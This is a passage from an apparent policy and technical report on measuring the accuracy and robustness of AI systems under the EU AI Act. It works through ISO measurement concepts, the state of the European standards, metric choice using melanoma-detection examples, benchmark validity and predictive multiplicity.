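| Readings (mm) | 10.4, 10.6, 10.5, 10.3, 10.7 | 9.2, 10.9, 10.1, 9.6, 10.2 |
| Average reading | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Bias | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation of the readings | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Typical size of error (root mean square) | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the readings, which for program A is 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. By that measure the two programs are about equally good. But A's maker can reduce the typical error to 0.14 mm by subtracting half a millimetre from every reading, whereas B has no consistent bias to subtract. Even without that correction, A is much better at showing whether a nodule has grown, because its bias cancels out when a radiologist compares two scans.

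Measurement precision also depends on what changes between repeats. ISO 5725 distinguishes repeatability, where the same people use the same equipment within a short time, from reproducibility, where laboratory, operator and equipment all differ. In its basic model, a reading is y = m + B + e, where m is the overall average, B is the laboratory's deviation from that average and e is the random error of that reading. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the variances of B and e. For example, if repeats within one hospital have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm and the deviations between hospitals have a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, the reproducibility standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 mm.

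Two readings of the same quantity differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations in 95% of cases. Two scans of an unchanged nodule would therefore seldom differ by more than 0.84 mm if both were done at the same hospital, but could easily differ by 1.4 mm if they were done at different ones. A measured growth of 1 mm is therefore good evidence of real growth only if both scans were done at the same hospital. A national health service scans patients at many hospitals, so it needs the 1.4 mm figure, even if the manufacturer has measured the 0.84 mm figure correctly.

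### What the definition presupposes

Measuring accuracy requires a reference value. The 1994 edition of ISO 5725 lists four sources for one: scientific theory, a value that a national or international organisation has certified by experiment, a consensus that an expert group has reached through joint experimental work, and, if none of these is available, the average of a specified set of measurements.

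AI testers rarely have either of the first two. In the retinopathy trial, three readers graded the images by majority vote, which supplied something like the third. For a recruitment tool, the developer may have only past recruiters' decisions about whom to interview, which don't show who deserved an interview.

An imperfect reference also distorts the score. Suppose a system and the experts who label its test cases each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5% of the time. The system appears less accurate than it is, and even a perfect system would score only 95%. If the system learned from the same experts and picked up their mistakes, its score can instead overstate its accuracy by rising above 95%.

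The measurement tradition also assumes a scale. ISO 5725 covers methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, and the vocabulary states that measurement does not apply to properties without magnitude, such as blood group. Labels such as "invite" and "reject" have no magnitude either, since one cannot be subtracted from the other. Strictly speaking, a classifier therefore does not measure anything, and its individual outputs have neither trueness nor measurement precision.

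Testing a classifier does produce a number, however, and the old terms precision and trueness describe that number well. A sensitivity measured on a small sample has poor precision, which appears as a wide confidence interval. The interval does not reveal poor trueness, which arises when performance in the clinic is estimated from unusually clear cases. The drop in the retinopathy system's sensitivity outside the laboratory was largely a problem of trueness, so adding more laboratory images would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

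### Correctness in the software and AI standards

Software engineers define correctness by requirements rather than reference values. ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 quality model for AI systems, keeps the older concept of functional correctness, which is roughly the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision its users need. It adds a note that AI systems, especially those based on machine learning, usually cannot be correct every time, so developers have to measure how often they are wrong. Functional correctness is the closest ISO concept to accuracy in the AI Act, because both depend on the system's task. Under both, someone must still decide what users need.

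ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers classification and builds its metrics from counts of true and false positives and negatives. These metrics include "accuracy", defined as the proportion of correct classifications. In their revision, ISO and IEC have extended the scope to regression, clustering and recommendation. Two laboratories that follow the specification should compute the same sensitivity from the same outputs. This consistency is useful, but it does not establish whether sensitivity was the right metric for the case. A separate project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers language systems. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework*, a 2024 call to national experts, listed it among the documents that were to supply the detail on accuracy for Europe.

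The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, uses an ISO definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to true values or to values "accepted as being true". The second option acknowledges that the true value may be unknown, in which case accuracy depends on the accepted value chosen as the reference. NIST also advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and to describe the test method.

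### Robustness "under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI, calls a system robust if it can maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens ISO's 24029 series on neural networks, gives the same definition. No system can meet it literally, because even a system that reads scans will fail if the scanner is unplugged. NIST's framework uses a softer ISO wording, "a variety of circumstances", which is achievable but just as vague, so the tester has to name the circumstances under either wording.

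Under this definition, a system can be robust while performing badly, because it only has to maintain "its level of performance". For example, a recruitment tool that picks candidates by tossing a coin performs no worse on scanned CVs than on clean ones, so it is perfectly robust. A robustness figure is therefore of little use without the performance figure it refers to.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the AI Act, turns the definition into two questions: which aspect of performance should stay stable, and which disturbances should the system withstand? It adds that the answers depend on the use case, the data and the model. For the recruitment tool, they might lead to a requirement that, unlike either ISO definition, can be tested: "sensitivity falls by no more than three percentage points when applicants send phone photographs of printed CVs".

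The ISO/IEC 24029 series sorts methods for testing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods show whether a system reaches a target on a given dataset. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within stated bounds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so another tester may not get the same result. According to ISO, testers do not currently use any of these methods to assess robustness as a whole, and instead combine several partial indicators. This is reason enough to doubt a single "robustness score" in marketing material.

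The series also treats adversarial examples as a robustness problem, so a provider that follows it will have to move its results on adversarial examples to the cybersecurity part of its AI Act documentation.

The overview is a technical report and contains no requirements. A second part, on formal methods, followed in 2023. The third part, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods and is still a draft, though voting on it has closed.

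### Where the European standards stand

An ISO document does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the European Commission rejects some. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had judged ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI in organisations, unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management, partly because "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in the two texts.

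CEN and CENELEC wrote their own standard instead, EN 18286 on quality management systems. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It changes rather little for accuracy and robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 supports Article 17, which covers the provider's organisation, and a company can manage its testing well even when the tests show that its product is poor.

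CEN and CENELEC planned to cover Article 15 in a single standard, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", the second part of a framework on trustworthy AI. Comments on a draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the project's entry at the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Two new projects began on 4 August 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists prEN 18229-4, on accuracy, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and prEN 18229-5, on robustness, in a separate entry. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

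The only reading that fits the records is that the new pair replaces the old draft, although none of these bodies states this explicitly. The split also matches the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas.

Old references to Part 2 will mislead people for a while. Its DIN entry is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency, so anyone who orders that draft for metrics probably won't find them. The robustness guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2. The guide is non-binding and is meant to help companies until the standards arrive.

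DIN lists no draft or expected date for either new part, but the timelines of other parts allow a rough estimate. Another DIN entry shows that Part 3, on human oversight, became a project on 29 May 2026 and had a draft dated September. Part 1, on logging, entered public enquiry, when anyone may comment, on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* puts its publication at 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the accuracy and robustness drafts reached enquiry in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the Commission could cite them around April 2028.

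That would be four months too late for providers of AI for recruitment and the other sensitive uses, who must comply from 2 December 2027, but just in time for products such as medical devices. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to speed up the work, described as exceptional in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Ten months later, however, the accuracy standard started again under a new number. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

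If the standards fail altogether, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", as it did for HIV tests. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plan to do so for the AI Act, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Procedure or numbers

The accuracy standard will most likely specify how providers should choose metrics, run tests and document the results, but let providers set the target score. StandICT.eu describes the planned Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", so the same text has to cover both an exam-marking system and a tool that assesses asylum claims, and no single sensitivity or error rate could suit both.

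A provider could also meet a requirement of 90% sensitivity by testing on easy cases if the requirement does not specify the test. The 99.5% specificity for HIV screening tests is meaningful because the specifications also prescribe the samples, which include blood from at least 5,000 unselected donors.

Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Deciding how many qualified applicants a machine may wrongly reject surely requires such interpretation, and engineers in a private committee are an odd choice to do it.

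If a standard doesn't set a threshold, however, the provider has to choose one. The provider has less legitimacy than the committee, has a commercial interest in the choice, and for most high-risk systems also carries out the conformity assessment. Two makers of recruitment tools could follow the same procedure, settle on minimum sensitivities of 80% and 95%, and both claim the presumption of conformity. An employer comparing the tools would learn from the standard only that each maker had written down its reasons.

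*Lost in Vagueness* argues that the planned standards are too general, even as procedural standards. The Commission's request calls for a range of technical options that a provider can weigh against the system's purpose, but the paper finds that the plans are not yet that detailed. It proposes several layers of standards, so that a general text does not have to cover everything.

The checklist the European Commission will use to assess the standards requires reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the product and its properties, not the company's competence or resources. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts that existed in February 2025 against this checklist, the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems. A standard that only told providers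 to select an appropriate metric and threshold would repeat the Act's word "appropriate" and would be unlikely to pass.

The layered approach seems the most sensible. A general standard can set the requirements that do not depend on how a system is used. It can require the provider to set the threshold before the test, report the raw counts and an interval, give figures for each group, and state who labelled the reference cases and how often they disagreed. Specific numbers belong in narrower standards, for tasks as well defined as HIV screening. Reading licence plates might qualify soon. Judging job applicants may never qualify, and for that task a standard can at best require the provider to document its choice so that an authority can challenge it.

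### The Ombudsman's request

Outsiders can see little of how the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up makes such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Earlier that year, it had counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

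The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be correct if some consultants call themselves independent. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's membership list does not show the experts' employers, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. CEN and CENELEC also share their working documents only with participating bodies.

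In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission defended the secrecy of drafts by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, as the Commission points out, but by then the committee has settled most of the text, and commenters see the chosen metric without the reasons for rejecting the others.

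The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. But the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standard-setting bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot give orders, so the effect depends on the Commission. The timing is good because the work on accuracy and robustness has only just restarted.

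### Four meanings side by side

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 15 | Medical device law | Measurement standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | Data about a person, in light of the purpose of processing them | The complete system, for its intended purpose | The device, for its intended purpose and patients | A measurement method or its results |
| What counts as an error | A false or outdated statement about that person | A failure at the task, weighted by the risk to people | A wrong result for a patient, or a reading outside the stated limits | The measured value minus the reference value |
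| Single errors or averages | A single error can be enough | Rates, overall and for relevant groups, over the system's life | Rates in a defined group of patients, with confidence intervals | Both: each reading has an error, while bias and standard deviation describe many readings |
| Who sets the threshold | Nobody sets an error rate; authorities and courts judge whether the controller took every reasonable step | The provider, who must justify it by the remaining risk and the state of the art | The manufacturer, often subject to outside review; the Commission for some high-risk diagnostic tests | Whoever needs the measurement |
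| What proof is expected | Correction without undue delay, and evidence of the steps taken | Declared metrics and levels, test records, technical documentation and monitoring | Technical and clinical evidence against criteria fixed beforehand | Repeated measurements against an accepted reference, with their uncertainty |

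## Choosing metrics and test data that match the legal error

A tester who knows what the law treats as an error still has to decide how to count it and which cases to test. These choices involve value judgments, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate with software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma. The tester lists the harm each type of error causes, picks metrics that measure each type separately, decides whether to combine the metrics, and draws the test cases from the people the system is for.

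### Starting from the harm

The accuracy guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, tells providers to justify each metric by the system's intended purpose and the risks to people they have identified. One of its worked examples is a system that classifies complaints to the police as true or false. According to AESIA, the main danger is that the system labels a genuine complaint as false and the complainant doesn't get proper treatment. A list of harms for this system and for melanoma software could look like this.

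| Error | Harm | Who finds out | Metric that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma called benign | Late treatment, possibly death | Often nobody, until the cancer has grown | Sensitivity |
| Harmless mole called suspicious | Worry, an unnecessary appointment or biopsy | The dermatologist, within weeks | Specificity, and the number of false alarms |
| Genuine complaint called false | A victim gets no proper investigation | The victim, who may be unable to prove it | Share of genuine complaints called false |
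| False complaint called genuine | Wasted police time, an innocent person under suspicion | Usually the investigator | Share of false complaints missed |

The third column matters for planning. Errors that nobody discovers need the most attention before release, because monitoring in use will not reveal them either.

### What "99.8%" can mean

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with an app whose claimed accuracy is "99.8%". Software that never reported melanoma could roughly match that score in the general population. Suppose three hypothetical systems each assess 100,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas. System A always answers "benign". System B has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. System C rarely reports melanoma, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9%.

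| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 0 | 190 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,980 | 100 |
| Proportion correct | 99.8% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Positive predictive value | none | 1.9% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.80% | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 92.5% | 75% |
| F1-score | 0% | 3.7% | 50% |

A finds no melanomas, yet its proportion correct is almost ten points higher than B's because of class imbalance, with 499 benign moles for every melanoma. C does no better than A on this metric because its 100 false alarms cancel out the 100 cancers it finds.

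The example is based on a claim about a different metric. Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) is about DERM, a product of the British company Skin Analytics, and the full headline includes the words "in ruling out cancer". According to Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024), 99.8% is DERM's negative predictive value, the share of its "no cancer" results that are right. The figure comes from a report for NHS England on more than 33,500 patients, in which dermatologists who saw patients in person reached 98.9%.

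That doesn't justify the headline, since System A's negative predictive value is also 99.8%. Whether the figure is impressive depends on how common cancer was among the patients. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service, reports that 6% of urgent skin referrals are confirmed as cancer. In such a group, always answering "benign" would give a negative predictive value of 94%. A value of 99.8% would mean one missed cancer in 500 benign results instead of 30, which would be impressive.

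Another announcement, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, credits DERM with "ruling out melanoma with 99.96% accuracy". Among the 100,000 imaginary moles, a system with B's specificity could miss 40 of the 200 melanomas and still reach 99.96%. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how many cancers the test contained and how many the software missed.

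### Whether to combine the metrics

Separate figures are clear but awkward when someone has to choose between systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe one way to combine them, which is to multiply the penalty for one type of error by a factor U. Let U be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed melanoma. The total cost of a system is then its false alarms plus U times its missed melanomas:

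- System A: 200U
- System B: 9,980 + 10U
- System C: 100 + 100U

A does the least harm if U is below 1, C if U is between 1 and about 110, and B if U is higher. The test results are the same in each case, so the choice of system depends only on how much worse a missed melanoma is judged to be than an unnecessary appointment. Ranking the systems by the proportion correct assumes that U equals 1 and the two errors are equally bad, which hardly any doctor would defend.

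Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that even assuming a valid U exists is ethically controversial, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The objection is serious, but a hospital that chooses C over B purely on these results behaves as if U were below 110, even if nobody states a value. Working out this implied range seems worthwhile even for people who would refuse to fix U in advance, because they may find that they can't defend the range.

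Ready-made metrics that combine both types of error already weight one against the other. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which engineers call balanced accuracy, corrects for class imbalance and ranks B first. In the imaginary population, one missed melanoma lowers it as much as 499 false alarms do. If 6% of patients had cancer, one missed cancer would count as much as about 16 false alarms. The weight changes only because cancer is more common in the second group, while the harm to the patient is the same in both.

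C has the best F1-score, even though it misses half the melanomas. Raising the parameter β in the more general F-score gives sensitivity more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect is non-linear, which makes it hard to translate a judgement about harm into a value of β. In this example, B overtakes C only when β exceeds about 7.4, but developers who want to favour sensitivity often choose 2. With a weighted sum, an outsider could at least see the weights directly.

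A provider that reports every metric separately still has to weigh them against each other when it sets a pass mark for each one. Separate reporting is still the better default for legal evidence. Annex IV of the AI Act requires separate figures for groups of people, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to metrics, though the Act doesn't say so. The provider can also report a combined score, with its weights and the reasons for them.

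AESIA's own examples show how easily the link between harm and metric breaks. For the police complaints it selects AUROC, the summary across all cut-offs, on the ground that 1 means perfect classification and 0.5 means none. The police, however, will use one cut-off. If 300 of 10,000 complaints are false, a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.96 could catch 270 of them and also call 970 genuine complaints false. Those 970 people suffer the very harm that AESIA identified, and AUROC does not reveal how many of them there are. The table of true and false positives and negatives does, and AESIA rightly adds it to the model's documentation. An annex to the guide also recommends a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity for unbalanced data. (The English version calls this an "accuracy-recall curve", so readers of the guide need to check which "accuracy" it means.)

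AESIA chooses discounted cumulative gain, a metric common in search engines, for a system that ranks employees for promotion. In its simplest form, each suitable person in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the score. If the company promotes the top five, a suitable employee who slips from fifth place to sixth loses the promotion, and the score falls by 0.03. If she slips from sixth to fiftieth, she loses nothing more, but the score falls by 0.18. The metric suits search results, where readers gradually lose interest as they move down the list. For promotions, the number of suitable employees ranked outside the top five is a closer measure of the harm.

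### Drawing test data from the population of use

A hospital study of DERM shows how much the choice of cases affects the result. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that the software assessed at a dermatology department in north-west England. For 353 lesions, they could compare DERM's answer with a laboratory examination of the tissue. Sensitivity was 95.3%, specificity was 21%, and negative predictive value was 85%, compared with 99.8% for the same product in the report for NHS England.

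The percentages are consistent with about 148 cancers among the 353 lesions, or 42%. This share is high because dermatologists biopsy only lesions that worry them. Most obviously harmless moles were therefore left out of the calculation, which lowers the measured specificity. The measured sensitivity may be too high because human reviewers discharged 231 other lesions without a biopsy, and any cancers among them weren't counted. Earnshaw and colleagues caution that the figures don't fully show how DERM would perform on its own.

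If no human checks the software, the lesions that matter most are those it marks for discharge. In the study, reviewers looked at 311 lesions that DERM had apparently marked for discharge, and four proved to be cancer. If the reviewers missed no others, a rough estimate of the negative predictive value is 307 out of 311, or 98.7%. Three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. If only the fourth counts as an error, the figure rises to 99.7%.

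A tester has to define who enters the test, which conditions count as positive, and how to establish the truth about people whom the system clears. The last is the hardest, because doctors can't cut out every harmless-looking mole to check it. They can instead follow the cleared patients for a year or two, or ask a panel to examine a random sample of them.

Excluding cases from the test data needs the same care. DERM does not assess children, lesions wider than 2.3 cm, moles under hair or tattoos, or the skin of palms and soles. A test may leave these cases out if the instructions for use also exclude them, but the same limits must then apply to the advertising. Excluding palms and soles affects people with dark skin more, because a larger share of their melanomas occurs there.

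**Groups within the test set.** Developers usually divide their data by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this is difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set of 1,000 patients may have the right number of women (500) and of people with dark skin (100), yet include only five dark-skinned women where the population would supply 50. Testing on those five shows almost nothing about how the system performs for that group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also consider camera type and case difficulty worth balancing.

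Some groups are too small in the available data to assess separately. Of the 1,230 lesions in the hospital study, 16 came from patients recorded as Asian and four from patients recorded as African. Four lesions, most of them probably benign, are too few to estimate sensitivity. (The next section deals with how many cases are enough.) NICE found that the evidence on DERM was mostly about white skin, and it recommends that a health professional also review the cases of people with black or brown skin while the company gathers more evidence. This is a good model for other systems. Where evidence about a group is missing, the provider can narrow the use or add a human check, and should not use the average in place of the missing figure.

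AESIA asks for test data that represent the intended purpose, but its police example departs from this in two ways. First, the developers collect complaints in equal proportion from each Spanish territory, to avoid a bias towards populous ones. This makes territories easier to compare, but if the developers pool the results, Ceuta counts as much as Madrid despite receiving far fewer complaints. To calculate a national figure, they should weight each territory by the number of complaints it receives. Second, the developers collect only complaints in Spanish. If the police in Catalonia or the Basque Country use the system on complaints in Catalan or Basque, the test doesn't cover those complaints.

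If a dataset has ten photographs of each patient and a developer puts a random fifth of all photographs in the test set, practically every test photograph will show a patient who also appears in the training data. The model can then score well by recognising patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the data by patient, which better reflects performance on new people but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of individual images.

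### Where benchmark scores mislead

A provider may prefer to cite a well-known benchmark instead of building a test. AESIA encourages this to some extent. It says that benchmarks must take account of the intended purpose, but it also tells providers to use the ones most common among researchers. Its examples include ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Scores on these collections can show which of two image models learns better, but they are not evidence of how well a model classifies moles. AESIA's advice to include a trivial baseline that always predicts the majority class is more useful, because the comparison would immediately show the problem with System A.

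Benchmarks also usually test a model on clean inputs, while legal requirements apply to the whole system. A benchmark of clean stored photographs has no images that the model cannot analyse. In the hospital study, DERM could not analyse the images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions (17%), so those patients depended on a human reviewer.

The right metric also depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. DERM named the exact diagnosis in 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, against 61.6% for dermatologists. This is partly deliberate, since NICE explains that DERM reports the more serious type when a lesion has features of several. That is prudent for deciding who sees a doctor, and sensitivity is the right metric for that use. But the doctor also sees the label and may be swayed by it, so Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". If the doctor sees the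 exact diagnosis, the share of exactly correct labels matters too.

Wrong labels in the test set are another danger. If the researchers had used the dermatologists' diagnoses as the correct answers, 38% of those 318 lesions would have been mislabeled. Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

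Bean and colleagues mainly study construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

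| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Papers define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% (of these definitions, 47.8% are contested) |
| Tasks include data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Authors chose tasks at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Authors chose tasks at least partly at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
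| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Authors present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The last figure is generous, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because most papers had a single main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate when two people reviewed the same paper (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Even so, a provider can't assume that a published benchmark comes with a sound argument for its validity. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

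In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, in the main analysis, compared how 48 of the benchmarks ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. But for benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations were often weak and sometimes negative. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

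BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its proportion-correct score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and BBQ scores correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A provider that relies on BBQ to show that its recruitment tool treats men and women alike may therefore have shown mainly that the underlying model reasons well.

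Weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues stress that "bias" may cover several distinct things, in which case two valid tests can disagree. Strong correlations can also mislead, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Tests of knowledge and reasoning could rank models alike even if they measure different abilities, much as taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older. The study does not separate out this general factor. The name of a benchmark is poor evidence of its content, and a provider therefore needs someone to read the individual test items.

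### When equally good models disagree about a person

Even a well-chosen metric on well-chosen data only describes performance across a group. Two recruitment tools can each be wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 applicants and have no errors in common. Both tools are right about 90% of applicants, yet 200 applicants would get the opposite decision if the employer had bought the other tool. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

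Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to measure it. The provider trains many versions of its model and keeps those whose proportion correct is within a chosen margin of the best one. For each person, the conflict ratio is the share of the kept models that are in the minority:

conflict ratio = min(models that answer yes, models that answer no) / all kept models

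If 110 of 200 models would invite an applicant and 90 would reject her, her conflict ratio is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. A second metric, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ.

How the provider varies the models matters more than how many it trains. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases were impossible to predict. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same data with different settings, the trees were so similar that much of the conflict between models didn't show up. They got close to the true amount with only 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data.

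Another experiment used records of American defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. For 48% of the people, at least one of 500 simple decision trees of similar quality disagreed with the others. An exhaustive search found more than two million such trees and raised the figure to 52%, so the method that needed less computation had already found most of the disagreement.

These percentages sound more alarming than they should, because they include every person for whom even one tree disagrees. A stricter level such as δ = 0.4, which the researchers also use, better measures how many decisions are close to a coin toss. Models described as "equally good" can also differ in accuracy. In an experiment on employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and the margin was ten percentage points, so the group could include models that were right only about 68% of the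 time. A provider should set the margin narrow enough that it would have been willing to sell any model within it.

Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on Annex IV, which requires accuracy figures for "specific persons or groups of persons". They take "specific persons" to include individuals. The wording allows this, but a provider can hardly report figures for applicants it doesn't know about. The researchers recognise this and suggest that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for each new case. They acknowledge that using it on everyone would go beyond deployers' present duties. An authority also seems unlikely to fault a provider merely for lacking such a tool. Still, the tool could help decide which cases a human should examine, and it takes little compute for small models. It is far less practical for a large language model, which few providers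 could afford to retrain 200 times.

A decision can also have a low conflict ratio and still be wrong. If past recruiters undervalued people with career breaks, all 200 models may learn to reject them, and the conflict ratio for those applicants will be close to zero. Finding the mistake would require comparing the models' decisions with reliable outcomes for that group.

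## Setting a pass mark and showing that it is met

Once a provider has chosen its metrics and test cases, it must decide what score is good enough and show that the system reaches it. The AI Act gives no number, but Article 9(8), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a required rate, such as finding at least 85% of suitable job applicants. "Prior defined" is clearer, and a provider that picks the pass mark after seeing the score does not comply, however good the score is.

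### Where the number can come from

A pass mark can be set by comparing the system with the people or procedure it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that this comparison depends on the system's role. They would require melanoma software to outperform dermatologists if it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

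They also ask, without answering, whether the comparison should be with the average human or the best one. The average seems the better starting point, because today's applicant gets whichever recruiter is on duty. The best recruiter is also hard to identify. If ten recruiters each assess 50 applications, the top score is partly luck. One reason to hold software to a higher standard than the average person is that a tool shared by many employers repeats its mistake at each one, whereas an applicant whom one recruiter wrongly rejects may succeed with another.

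There is no human baseline when the procedure is new or nobody has measured how well people perform it. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. The models averaged 56% on medicine subsidies, but Epstein had no score for doctors to show whether that is better or worse than current practice.

The comparison is also unreliable when experts disagree about the right answers. If two recruiters agree on 80% of applications, a tool that matches one of them 85% of the time agrees with her more often than her colleague does, but it may still be wrong about who can do the job. A sounder comparison would judge the tool and the recruiters against a measure that depends on neither's judgment, such as how a randomly chosen group of applicants later performed in the job.

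A pass mark can be based on the state of the art, but the scores of comparable systems are useful only if they come from comparable tests, and they go out of date. AESIA's accuracy guide, dated December 2025, still lists AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the first three GPT models among its reference models, and beating those would prove very little. Where every existing system performs poorly, a new system that only matches the best of them will not reduce the harm caused by errors.

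A pass mark can be based on how much harm is tolerable, even for a new procedure. Suppose 2,000 suitable people apply to an employer each year, and the employer decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 300 of them. The tool must then identify at least 85% of the suitable applicants. If the number of suitable applicants doubles, the same pass mark would allow 600 wrongful rejections, so the employer needs to review the mark when use grows.

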